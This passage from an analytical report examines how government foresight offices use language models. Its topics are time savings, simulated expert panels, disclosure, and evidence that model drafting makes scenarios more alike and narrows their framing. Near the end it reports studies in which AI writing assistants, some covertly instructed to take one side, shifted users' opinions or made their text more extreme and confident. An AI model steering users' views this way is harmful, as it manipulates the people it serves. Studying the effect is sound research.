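*Outsmarting uncertainty*, from Queensland University of Technology (QUT), reports much larger savings in an Australian government pilot than the 10–15% in the survey. Staff hours fell by 60–70% and costs by about 60%, and the team produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four.

The two figures are compatible, because the total saving depends on how much of the project uses AI. If summarising documents takes 30% of staff time and a model halves it, the whole project needs only 15% fewer hours. If the model removes 80% of the hours from 80% of the work, the project needs 64% fewer. The Australian team used AI throughout, from preparation and data collection to analysis and synthesis. But QUT's account also promotes the university's services, so it is likely to emphasise the best results.

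Doubling the number of scenarios also leaves less time for each one. Suppose the old process took 100 hours for four scenarios, or 25 hours each. If the new process cuts the total time by 65%, eight scenarios take 35 hours, or about 4.4 hours each, including the experts' checking. Eight scenarios may also be no more varied than four.

The largest saving, 95.2% of the manual effort of extracting information, came from software that recognises passages with the same meaning and merges them. Such software usually converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

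similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. The software treats passages that score above a chosen threshold as duplicates.

Software that removes near-duplicates could mishandle likelihood terms. "Fully automated attacks are likely by 2030" and "Fully automated attacks are unlikely by 2030" cover the same subject and differ by one word, so they may score as near-duplicates. If the software keeps only one of them, no expert will see that two sources disagreed. A team could test for this by running a few such pairs through the software.

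QUT recommends that experts check the model's output and that every insight be traceable to a source document. It also suggests using hallucinations, which are facts the model invents, to explore unusual scenarios, whereas the OECD staff members tell users to check for them. Both can be right, because an invented event may improve a scenario even though an invented fact in the evidence chapter makes the study wrong.

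### Panels of simulated experts

A language model can also stand in for the experts. In a Delphi study, a facilitator sends anonymous questionnaires to a panel, summarises the answers and sends new questions, usually until the experts roughly agree. Most panels have 15 to 20 members, some of whom drop out or get tired.

*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) reports an academic trial in which one small model, GPT-4o mini, played both the facilitator and every expert. The topic was the future of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The procedure had five steps:

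1. The researchers wrote the first open questions. Software gave each simulated expert a random nationality, education, type and field of experience, and specialism.
2. The model answered the questions briefly in each of these roles.
3. As facilitator, the model turned the answers into survey questions, which the simulated experts answered on a scale from 1 to 5.
4. The facilitator wrote new open questions based on the average ratings.
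5. Software removed questions that were too similar, and the next round began.

In the last step, the software used cosine similarity first to remove near-duplicate questions, then to repeatedly drop the question with the highest average similarity to the others. Suppose questions A and B have a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.3. The averages are 0.65 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.40 for C, so the software drops A first.

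The researchers stopped after five rounds whether or not the panel agreed, and ran the study three times. The results highlighted geopolitical tensions, economic inequality and regulation as influences on generative AI. These themes are familiar, which is broadly consistent with the Finnish finding about open questions. Repeating the study shows whether the results are stable, but stable results can still be wrong because a model may make the same mistake in every run.

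The researchers argue that simulated experts avoid the bandwagon effect, in which panel members drift towards the popular view. That may be true, but experts who all come from one model may share its errors from the start. If every expert's error is about the same size and the average correlation between two experts' errors is ρ, a panel of n experts is worth only this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

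Twenty people with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about seven independent experts (20/2.9), while 20 simulated experts with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to little more than one (20/16.2). Both correlations are invented, and the study did not measure them. If the correlation between simulated experts were high, adding more of them would hardly help, but adding real experts or different models might.

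Using only average ratings also hides disagreement. If half the panel answers 1 and half answers 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had answered 3. Facilitators of human panels can look at the spread and ask about the most controversial points, but the researchers left out this step. Sherman Kent's colleagues took "a serious possibility" to mean odds anywhere from 20% to 80%, and averaging their answers might have made them appear to agree on even odds.

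The researchers acknowledge that the model's knowledge stops at a certain date and that the results are sensitive to the starting conditions. A foresight office could still use a simulated panel to test a questionnaire before sending it to real experts, but reporting the panel's answers as expert opinion would be misleading.

### What official studies disclose

GO-Science explains in a note to its first set of AI scenarios that AI tools fully or partly generated some of the text and images, and that this content is labelled. It used the tools as an experiment to illustrate what AI could do at the time. Some captions name the image tool, DALL-E 3, and describe the prompt. GO-Science kept flawed images, such as one of a group of experts signing a table, to show the tools' weaknesses.

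Labels work well for a finished image or a block of text, but less well when an editor revises a model's summary of evidence or its rewrite of a paragraph, since no single passage then clearly belongs to the model. Descriptions of method may not show whether a model was used either. GO-Science rewrote its evidence base for the 2026 update through desk research, expert workshops and peer review, and "desk research" could mean reading by a person or by a language model.

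Finland's 2025 and 2026 studies disclose AI assistance in their titles. Nobody seems to have counted how many other government foresight studies contain text from a language model, or how many of those disclose it. The OECD and World Economic Forum survey gives no figure for disclosure. Only 27% of the AI users in the survey worked in organisations with formal ethical guidelines for using AI, so many offices probably let individual authors decide whether to disclose it.

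Some public bodies are still working out their rules. In *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*, the German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB) describes testing tools for specific tasks, developing shared prompts, and comparing models on local computers with those in the cloud. Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues ask in *Generative AI in policy-oriented technology assessment* how far technology assessment can still meet its quality criteria when generative AI contributes.

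The climate panel faces similar decisions, starting with whether to use AI to find relevant research. SWP (2025), a German institute for international affairs, points out that readers also have reason to use AI, because the panel's full report runs to about 8,000 pages and the shortest summary to 34. A disclosure note covers only what the authors did, so an official can't learn from it that a colleague later used a chatbot to summarize the report.

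The OECD staff members advise offices to disclose where and how they used generative AI. At the end of their own article, they write that they used it to brainstorm and to "improve language and readability". The rewriting experiments showed that even a plain paraphrase can change how certain a sentence sounds, so editing for readability can go beyond proofreading. If a study contains likelihood terms, an office could make its disclosure more useful by stating who chose them and whether that person checked them after the model's last edit.

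## Whether drafting with language models makes scenarios more alike

Foresight offices that draft with language models can disclose every use and still publish much the same scenarios as each other. This would be homogenisation, a fall in the variety across a set of texts or ideas, even where each one is good. Researchers have repeatedly found it in experiments on stories, metaphors and product ideas. The limited evidence from foresight also suggests it, but mostly concerns old models.

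Scenarios could become more alike within one set, across offices that use the same model, or across offices that use different models. If the scenarios in a set resemble each other, officials test their policy against nearly the same future several times. Sameness across offices is harder to notice, because each set can look varied on its own. If ten offices work independently and each has a 20% chance of including some unusual but important development, the chance that at least one includes it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If they all rely on one model that makes the same choice every time, the chance is 20%. Using different models would raise that chance only if the models made different choices.

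### Measuring the variety in a scenario set

GO-Science scored its first five AI scenarios from 1 to 5 on capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation, so anyone can measure how far apart they are. A simple measure is the city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each factor:

distance(A, B) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₅ − b₅|

"Unpredictable Advanced AI" has the scores 5, 5, 1, 2 and 1, and "AI Disrupts the Workforce" has 4, 1, 5, 3 and 1. The distance between them is 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 10. Five scenarios make ten pairs:

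| | Workforce | Wild West | Knife's Edge | Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Workforce | | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Wild West | | | 10 | 10 |
| Knife's Edge | | | | 8 |

The ten pairwise distances sum to 88, so their mean is 8.8. Two scenarios can be at most 20 apart (four points on each of five factors), but five scenarios can't all be that far from each other. On any one factor, they vary most when two are at one end of the scale and three are at the other. Six pairs then differ by 4 points and the other four don't differ, which gives a mean of 2.4. The highest possible mean over five factors is therefore 12, and the mean for the GO-Science set is 73% of that.

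Two scores picked at random from 1 to 5 differ by 1.6 on average, so random scores on five factors would give a mean distance of 8. The GO-Science set is only slightly more varied than that. This is only a weak criticism of the set, because random scores would ignore whether a combination could happen. Access contributes 2.4 to the set's mean distance, the maximum possible for one factor, while global cooperation contributes only 1.0 because no scenario scores above 3 on it.

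The mean can also be misleading because it can stay high when scenarios are duplicated. A set with three copies of one extreme scenario and two copies of its opposite would reach the maximum of 12, though it contains only two distinct futures. If a team added an exact copy of each GO-Science scenario, the mean for all ten would fall only from 8.8 to 7.8. An office that uses a model to double its number of scenarios should therefore also check the smallest distance between any two of them. In the GO-Science set, the smallest distance is 5, shared by two pairs: "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "AI 'Wild West'", and "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge".

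To compare two offices, one could measure the distance from each scenario to the nearest one in the other office's set, then average those distances. Two identical sets would score zero, even though the mean distance between scenarios within each set would still be 8.8.

These scores leave out most of a story's content. Two scenarios with the same five scores could have different actors and causes, and a set might have looked more or less varied if the team had scored other factors. For free text, researchers usually use the cosine similarity of embeddings, the measure that software uses to find duplicate passages. On this measure, a higher number means less variety.

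### How alike the answers of language models are

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot. About a fifth concerned hypothetical scenarios. The researchers tested more than 70 models on 100 of the questions and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times, at settings that allow a fair amount of randomness. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers exceeded 0.8.

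Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in China and the United States, used several of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases.

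Jiang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but they warn against treating those pairs as a matched baseline for the 0.8 figure. Most of the random pairs answered different questions, while answers to the same question share a subject and would be fairly similar whoever wrote them. Comparing models with people who respond to the same prompt is more informative.

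Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) made that comparison with short fiction in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*. They took 44 prompts from an online forum for amateur writers and popular stories of 200 to 300 words that people had posted in response. To reduce copying, they used only pairs of stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. Ten models then wrote two stories for each prompt.

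The researchers used software to pick which of two stories had a plot more similar to that of a reference story. The software broke each story into themes, actions and outcomes and compared their embeddings, making 53,240 such comparisons. In a check on 100 comparisons, its choices matched those of human judges 82% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 86% of the time.

When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, the software usually picked that candidate, doing so in roughly 80–90% of cases for six of the seven larger models. When the reference and one candidate were both written by people, it picked the human candidate only 31% of the time.

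The two human stories came from different authors, while the two model stories came from one model. The comparison therefore suits the question of whether two offices using the same chatbot would write more similar scenarios than two offices with their own writers. It would not be a fair test of whether a model repeats itself more than a person does.

Switching to a different model added less variety than switching to a different person. When human judges were given a model's story as the reference, they rated another model's story as closer to it than a human's in 91% of their judgements, though they made only 28 comparisons of this kind.

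The best models wrote stories that were close to everyone's. In a separate test with GPT-5 as the judge, a person's story was closer to a leading model's story than to another person's in 93% of the confident judgements. The models seem to write something like an average story, which would be closer to each person's story than most people's stories are to each other. If the same is true of scenarios, reviewers who read AI drafts one at a time will find each one reasonable and notice nothing wrong.

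### Why the answers converge

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that training language models to predict what comes next favours typical text over rare expressions and unusual reasoning. But prediction alone doesn't have to reduce variety. As an invented example, suppose 40% of experts would open an AI scenario with mass unemployment and 2% would choose each of 30 other openings. A model that copied these proportions exactly would open with mass unemployment 40% of the time, just as often as the experts.

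Variety falls when something makes the common answer even more common. Users can do this themselves with temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of i = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all j)

At T = 1, nothing changes. At T = 0.5, unemployment has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the 30 rarer openings have 30 × 0.02² = 0.012 between them, so unemployment now opens about 93% of the scenarios. At T = 2, it opens about 13%. (Real models apply the formula to each word or fragment of a word, so the effect on whole ideas is less direct.)

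Post-training can have a similar effect even if the temperature stays the same, because it makes the answers that raters favour more probable. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which training on human ratings made models better at following instructions but less varied in style.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that much of the convergence arises before the later stages of post-training. They repeated the test from *Artificial Hivemind* on four open models, using the versions that the developers had released from each stage of post-training. After the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers but not yet from ratings, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most questions. The later stages raised it only modestly.

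The researchers then tried to change which metaphors a model converged on. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which had not yet had any post-training, on about 950 general examples, 30 metaphors on unrelated topics, and one example that compared time to a sandwich. The model did not pick up the sandwich comparison, and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. When the single added example used an image the model already tended to use, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. The model needed five to seven copies of an implausible example about time to learn it.

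Even without post-training, a small change to the prompt made each model's answers more alike. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 only the start of a sentence about time, its metaphors varied and included a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, it wrote about a river 87% of the time. Two other models converged on a thief. This suggests that a model's most common answers come from its original training text, and that writing in the voice of a helpful assistant makes them more frequent.

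These results come from metaphors on five topics, and the training experiments used one small model. Researchers also disagree about whether post-training reduces variety. Fortier and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on human preferences produced more diversity than earlier versions when the measure also accounted for quality. This is plausible because some of the variety in a model's output before post-training is nonsense. But if the convergence starts in the original training, developers may struggle to remove it with better post-training alone, and offices shouldn't assume the next model will fix it.

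### When people write with a model

Offices could restore variety when they edit a model's draft, but in most experiments people don't. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reviews several of these experiments, including one by Doshi and Hauser in which stories written with AI ideas were rated more creative but were more similar to each other. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a reanalysis of an experiment in which people thought up toys, gifts and new uses for household objects. In toy design, the most extreme case, only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those that people produced alone.

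The effect depends on which part of the work the model does. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors, each with a short explanation. One group worked alone, another received ideas from a model, and a third thought of their own metaphors and had the model's help only with the explanations. They then measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on its topic, so a lower score means more variety.

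| How people wrote | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Own ideas, AI explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |

AI ideas made the metaphors clearly more alike, while AI explanations made no significant difference to them. Non-native speakers produced the more varied metaphors when they worked alone, and this advantage was no longer detectable when the ideas came from AI. (The evidence that AI caused the advantage to shrink is weak, since the test for that difference was not statistically significant.)

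Separate evaluators, who did not know which metaphors had involved AI, gave higher creativity ratings to people who had received AI ideas. This creates a conflict for governments, because each office that lets a model suggest scenarios may get a better report while the reports across government become more alike. No single office has much reason to stop, and its own reviewers will see only the improvement.

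When Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors together with their explanations, the texts with AI explanations had become more alike too. The model had not changed the ideas but had made the wording more uniform in style. An office might accept that, because officials test policies against a scenario's events, not its style. However, models that rewrite text also tend to change how certain it sounds, so someone would still have to check the likelihood terms.

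These experiments may understate the effect in some offices. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most research a person is in charge and AI offers suggestions, whereas in newer ways of working AI does most of the writing and a person contributes at one stage. The OECD's seven-prompt procedure resembles the newer arrangement because the model lists the disruptions, combines them and writes the stories.

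### What the evidence from foresight shows

*Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (Kozachek, 2023) makes the most direct comparison of human and AI scenarios. Software gathered scenarios about Europe from 238 reports by public institutions and similar bodies and condensed them into 1,080 short texts. Each model then wrote 1,080 one-sentence scenarios on the same 12 subjects, such as education and ecology, for 2030, 2040 and 2050. The prompts included human examples to imitate.

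The human collection contained 4,002 different words and GPT-4's contained 2,261, which is 44% fewer. The human scenarios were about 16% longer, but even if vocabulary grew in proportion to length, the extra text would account for only about 540 of the 1,741-word difference.

The models also repeated content across dates. GPT-4 described renewable hydrogen as an established energy source in 2030, 2040 and 2050. GPT-3.5 used the same sentence about hydrogen for all three years. A planner could not use these scenarios to see how the technology might develop over the two decades.

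Forty-two specialists in foresight, AI and language technology could not tell the human scenarios from the AI ones, and rated the human ones least human-like. As with the short stories, checking scenarios one at a time did not reveal the problem with the collection.

The design probably exaggerated the difference. The human scenarios came from hundreds of reports, while each model worked from one template. Kozachek also limited GPT-3.5 to the most probable words making up half of the total probability, which would reduce variety in any model. The number of different words is also only a rough measure of the number of different ideas. The models are now more than three years old, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison with current ones or with full-length scenarios.

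Trials of the Time Machine, a GPT-4 tool, involved 222 participants, including hospital executives, academics and environmentalists. In six workshops, small groups proposed a hypothesis about the future and chose up to four trends from a deck of 80 cards, and the tool then wrote a scenario. Across the 198 scenarios, respondents said in about 77% of answers that the scenario had generated debate and in 68% that it had contributed new ideas. These figures are averages of the six workshops, weighted by their number of scenarios.

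This is decent evidence that AI scenarios can be useful in a workshop, but very weak evidence about how varied they are. The tool could give every group the same idea, and it could still be new to each of them. The trials had no comparison group that wrote scenarios without AI, and they did not measure how similar the 198 scenarios were. Participants did notice one common feature, the tool's tendency to be optimistic about technology.

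In *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, a policy brief for a United Nations forum, Carlsen (2024) tested whether a chatbot could judge the variety among scenarios rather than produce it. Climate researchers use five standard storylines about how society might develop up to 2100, and Carlsen had calculated the distance between each pair. ChatGPT-3.5 correctly grouped the second and fourth storylines, the closest pair at 2.2. It also grouped the first and fifth, although the first was slightly closer to the second (3.7, compared with 3.9). It picked out the third as the most unusual, but by Carlsen's figures the fifth was slightly more unusual.

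The test took less than 15 minutes, so an office could use a chatbot to quickly check its own drafts. But this was a single conversation about five texts. The storylines are also well known in climate research. ChatGPT's training data may have included published comparisons of them, so an office's unpublished scenarios would be a harder test.

People had already narrowed the range of scenarios considerably before language models arrived. Carlsen notes that the vast majority of scenarios about sustainable development fit one of six familiar types, such as business as usual or competition between regions. Language models may narrow the range further, and Kozachek's vocabulary counts suggest that older models did.

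How an office uses a model probably matters too. *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI* (Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri, 2025) found that innovation managers used ChatGPT for corporate foresight in three ways. Some delegated the whole task, some looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and some retrieved information to support their own thinking. These approaches affected how deep and diverse the exercise was.

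### How far the results on stories carry over

The short-story results probably apply best to offices that give a model a brief prompt and keep most of what it writes. The Finnish researchers noticed something similar when their open questions about robots produced the most probable and best-known answers. Scenarios, unlike fiction, also have to be plausible, which may make a model favour familiar events even more.

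The results apply less well if people decide how the scenarios differ before the model writes anything. GO-Science, for example, reduced 32 combinations to 13 and then 5 before finishing any narratives. A model drafting those narratives could not have removed the difference between high and low capability without ignoring its instructions, but it could still have used the same kinds of company, accident and government response in all five. The average distance between the scores would still be 8.8, even though officials would be reading five versions of nearly the same story.

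Similarity is also less clearly a fault in foresight than in fiction. If two offices both write that a chip shortage could slow AI down, they may have read the same good evidence. Agreement becomes a problem when it comes from a shared source such as a language model, because officials may mistake it for independent confirmation. Ten reports that all describe mass unemployment seem to provide strong support for planning around it, but if one model suggested it to all ten offices, that support is closer to what a single report would provide.

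### Temperature, prompts and more models

The easiest remedies did little to make stories less alike. Thennal D K and Hatzel tested temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 on three versions of a small model, saved at successive stages of post-training. For the version trained only on examples, the judge matched a story with the other story from that version in 99% of comparisons at first, but in only 77% as the temperature rose. The rate hardly changed for the versions later trained on preferences, which are closer to what offices use.

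The researchers also showed each model all the stories that models had already written for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible. A model's stories became less like its own earlier ones, but they remained much closer to other models' stories than to people's.

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, which allows a high temperature but blocks words that are too improbable in context. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

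Giving a model different personalities has not solved the problem either. Using three models, Dong and Yakura simulated a writer for each person in their experiment, matching age, education, first language and other traits. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, including the people who had received AI ideas. The best model reached 75% of the variety of people working alone. Having simulated non-native speakers write in their own languages increased variety somewhat, but not to the human level. One model became more varied than the rest at a temperature of 2.0, but about one word in seven was then gibberish. Software had randomly assigned backgrounds to the experts in the simulated Delphi panel, who probably also differed less than their descriptions did.

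Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models, which is common advice, may not bring real variety. It probably helps a little, because in their data the average similarity was 0.71 to 0.82 between responses from different models and usually above 0.8 between responses from the same model. An office that already pays for two models may as well use both, but it shouldn't treat agreement between them as independent confirmation.

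### Starting from different material

Changing what goes into the model seems more promising. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, people who supplied the ideas kept nearly all of their variety, and the researchers cite other studies in which people kept more original ideas if they thought on their own before consulting a model. An office that follows the OECD's procedure could therefore have each expert list possible disruptions before anyone opens the chatbot.

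The Time Machine's cards do something similar. There are about 1.6 million ways to choose four cards from 80, so two groups will rarely give the tool the same starting point. Fortier and colleagues found that examples in a prompt can also steer a model. When they used metaphors about nature as examples, the answers shifted towards seeds, mist and fog. Unusual examples reduced convergence only moderately, though, and no one seems to have measured whether different cards or source documents make scenarios more varied.

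An office could also draft more scenarios than it needs and keep a varied selection. GO-Science had 13 candidates, and there are 1,287 ways to choose five of them. A computer could quickly calculate the mean and smallest distances between scenarios in each set, and the experts could then vote among the few most varied sets. Selecting by distance favours extreme scenarios, so the experts would have to watch for implausible ones. It also can't add a future that is missing from the candidates.

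### Listing every outcome with Polyscene

Abdelwahed and colleagues designed their software, Polyscene, to require variety. It uses logical rules to search possible chains of events instead of predicting text. The analyst chooses a few drivers, the factors that distinguish one future from another, and sets a budget, the largest number of events a story may contain. Polyscene returns one scenario for each combination of driver outcomes that an acceptable story can reach within the budget.

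The researchers explain it with a simplified version of Shell's oil exercise. Two drivers, whether the oil cartel stays united and whether the region goes to war, give four possible outcomes. Shell expected a united cartel and peace. Polyscene leaves out the expected outcome because a scenario should challenge the organisation, so at most three remain.

In one acceptable story, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally Israel, and the cartel responds with an embargo. Each event makes the next one possible, the United States and the cartel both act in line with their aims, and the story ends with a change in something Shell cares about, the importer's capacity to withstand economic harm. Polyscene would reject the story as irrelevant if it stopped after the resupply, because that capacity would be unchanged. It would also reject the story as inconsistent if the cartel split up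 after imposing the embargo, because a divided cartel could not enforce one.

In a larger test, the researchers modelled six countries as of 1 January 2021. Each of the 15 pairs of countries could be at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. With a budget of five events, Polyscene returned eight scenarios, in which a total of five pairs went to war. Three of the 15 pairs went to war over the next five years, and all three were among those five. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2% of the time.

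That is impressive, but the researchers built the model after the wars happened. They took the starting relationships from 2021 data, but hindsight may have influenced which countries and events they included. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included its blockage in March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but missed the production stops of January 2024.

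Polyscene guarantees that no two scenarios have the same outcome on the drivers, but they can still be similar. Two of the conflict scenarios, for example, could differ over only one pair of countries. Polyscene also gives no probabilities, so an official would still not know which of the eight scenarios deserved the most attention.

The analyst must still choose the drivers, the budget, the possible events and their conditions, what each actor wants, what the organisation cares about and which outcome it expects. A gap in any of these can remove a future without warning. In the oil example, if the analyst forgets to record that the cartel wants an embargo, Polyscene rejects the disruption story because the cartel has no recorded reason to act. An office could save a lot of work by asking a language model to suggest the events and aims. But ten offices that asked the same model would probably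 get similar lists, and therefore similar scenarios, however thoroughly Polyscene searched them.

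## Whether drafting with language models entrenches existing framings

A varied set of scenarios can still have a narrow framing, meaning a narrow choice of which factors, actors and questions matter. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues describe a workshop on the future of recycling in the Swedish municipality of Borås. Managers chose one direction for each of seven themes, such as whether sorting waste becomes simpler or more complex, and ChatGPT turned each selection into a story. Five themes had two possible directions and two had three, which gives 2⁵ × 3² = 288 combinations. None of them is about whether people will buy less, because that was not a theme.

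The distances between scenarios in the previous section can't reveal this kind of gap, because they compare scores only on factors the team has already chosen. A set of AI scenarios could reach the maximum distance and still omit public acceptance of the technology.

In Borås, people fixed the framing before the model wrote anything. A model given more freedom could entrench a framing by favouring certain topics, anchoring the people who edit its drafts, supplying text used to train later models, or carrying over the outlook of its main training languages or its developer. Experiments support the first two fairly well, though none took place in foresight offices. The other two are mostly inferred when the subject is AI.

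### Topics that models raise and drop

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) measured which climate solutions language models mention and how post-training changes the mix. It tested 29 models. Twenty-four came from eight open families, each with a base model (one without post-training), a post-trained model of similar size and a larger post-trained one. The other five were the specialised model ClimateGPT and four fast, cheap models from leading developers.

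Each model responded 50 times to each of 64 wordings of the same request. One wording asked for a one-sentence description of the best concrete approach to resolving the climate crisis. Software extracted key terms from the 92,800 answers, and the researchers sorted the terms into 48 topics, partly by hand. They then estimated how post-training changed the odds of each topic appearing, allowing for differences between model families and between wordings.

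The odds of an answer mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for the large post-trained models as for the base models. Peter and colleagues describe this as almost 50 times more likely, which overstates the difference. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20% of answers (an invented figure), its odds would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 45 gives odds of about 11, or a probability of 92%, so the topic would appear 4.6 times as often, which is still a large change.

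Socio-political approaches and alternative economic systems became rarer after post-training. A second test, on poverty and homelessness, showed a similar narrowing. The odds of universal basic income appearing rose about 27-fold, while the odds for reforming how landlords operate fell by a factor of about 22.

The choice of model matters too. Nuclear energy became rarer in the open models after post-training but appeared much more often in the leading developers' models. An office that switched from an open model to one of these might see more nuclear power in its drafts even though the evidence had not changed.

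These results have several limitations. A one-sentence answer about the "best" solution leaves little room for alternatives, and renewable energy may simply be a good answer. The base models received a sentence to complete, while the post-trained models received an instruction. Fortier and colleagues' metaphor experiments showed that small changes to a prompt can make answers much more alike, so post-training may not explain the whole shift. The comparison is with base models, so it doesn't show that a model covers less than a group of experts would.

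Even so, this is good evidence that models have consistent preferences among topics. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the future of AI. Peter and colleagues see a bias towards technical fixes in the climate results. If that bias carried over, a draft on AI would emphasise computing power and capability and neglect who owns the systems. But universal basic income is hardly a technical fix, so it is difficult to predict which topics would get less attention.

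The researchers also asked the four leading models to list 15 ideas and make them bolder and more different before answering. Fewer answers then mentioned renewable energy, but alternative economic systems remained almost absent and clean transport became rarer. The researchers scored only the final sentence, whereas a foresight office would care more about the list, which may well have been broader. ClimateGPT stayed closest to the base models' range of topics, so a specialised model might help.

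### What writers do with the suggestions

People could add the missing topics when they edit a draft, but experiments suggest that they often follow the model instead.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had covertly instructed to argue one side. People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

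Participants' opinions shifted as well. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the positive assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

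Some of the same researchers found the effect again in a larger study, with 2,582 participants in two experiments, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, suggestions in favour of standardised testing in schools moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

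In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance and warned some participants about the bias, either before or just after they wrote. The warnings did not reduce the shift in opinions. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped". The study did not measure whether the new opinions lasted.

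However, people with opposing opinions can share a framing. Two people can disagree about whether AI will destroy jobs while both treating jobs as the issue. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring framing by tracking topics across 1,291 writing sessions. The essays were again about social media, and the assistants were one-sided. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds of that topic appearing in their essay were about four times as high. Counting only the text people wrote themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

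These figures probably exaggerate how much the assistant influenced people, because it continued whatever they had typed. Someone already writing about addiction would have received more suggestions about addiction. The comparison between groups is better evidence, since the researchers set each assistant's stance. People with the critical assistant wrote more about harms, people with the positive one wrote more about benefits, and both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

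Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions, and the interviews help explain why editing may not remove a framing. One writer deleted "overall" from the suggested claim that "overall, social media is good for society", which made the claim more cautious but left it as the point under discussion. Another argued against the suggestions, and so wrote about topics the assistant had introduced. Similarly, a reviewer in a foresight office could change "AI will displace many workers" to "AI may displace many workers", which would correct the likelihood but leave the paragraph about displacement.

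In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary assistants that, like those in most offices, had not been told to take sides. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version from the person's rating, bullet points or paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of these versions and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

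Readers who didn't know which versions involved AI judged the AI-assisted ones 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales. Warning the writers about such distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited or which version they preferred. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the added extremity either. Starting from more human text reduced the distortion, which averaged about 10 points across 20 measures when the model worked from a rating or bullet points, and 5 to 6 points when it worked from a full paragraph.

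In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a shift towards neutrality instead. They ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a chatbot. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among people who had the chatbot write much of the text. These people chose to rely on it, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with. The two results are compatible if a model strengthens a position that the writer gives it but otherwise avoids taking one.

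The evidence that AI drafts anchor writers is strong for short opinion pieces by paid volunteers. A foresight study involves workshop participants, editors and peer reviewers, who have more time and more at stake than those volunteers. They might restore what a draft leaves out, but nobody seems to have tested this.

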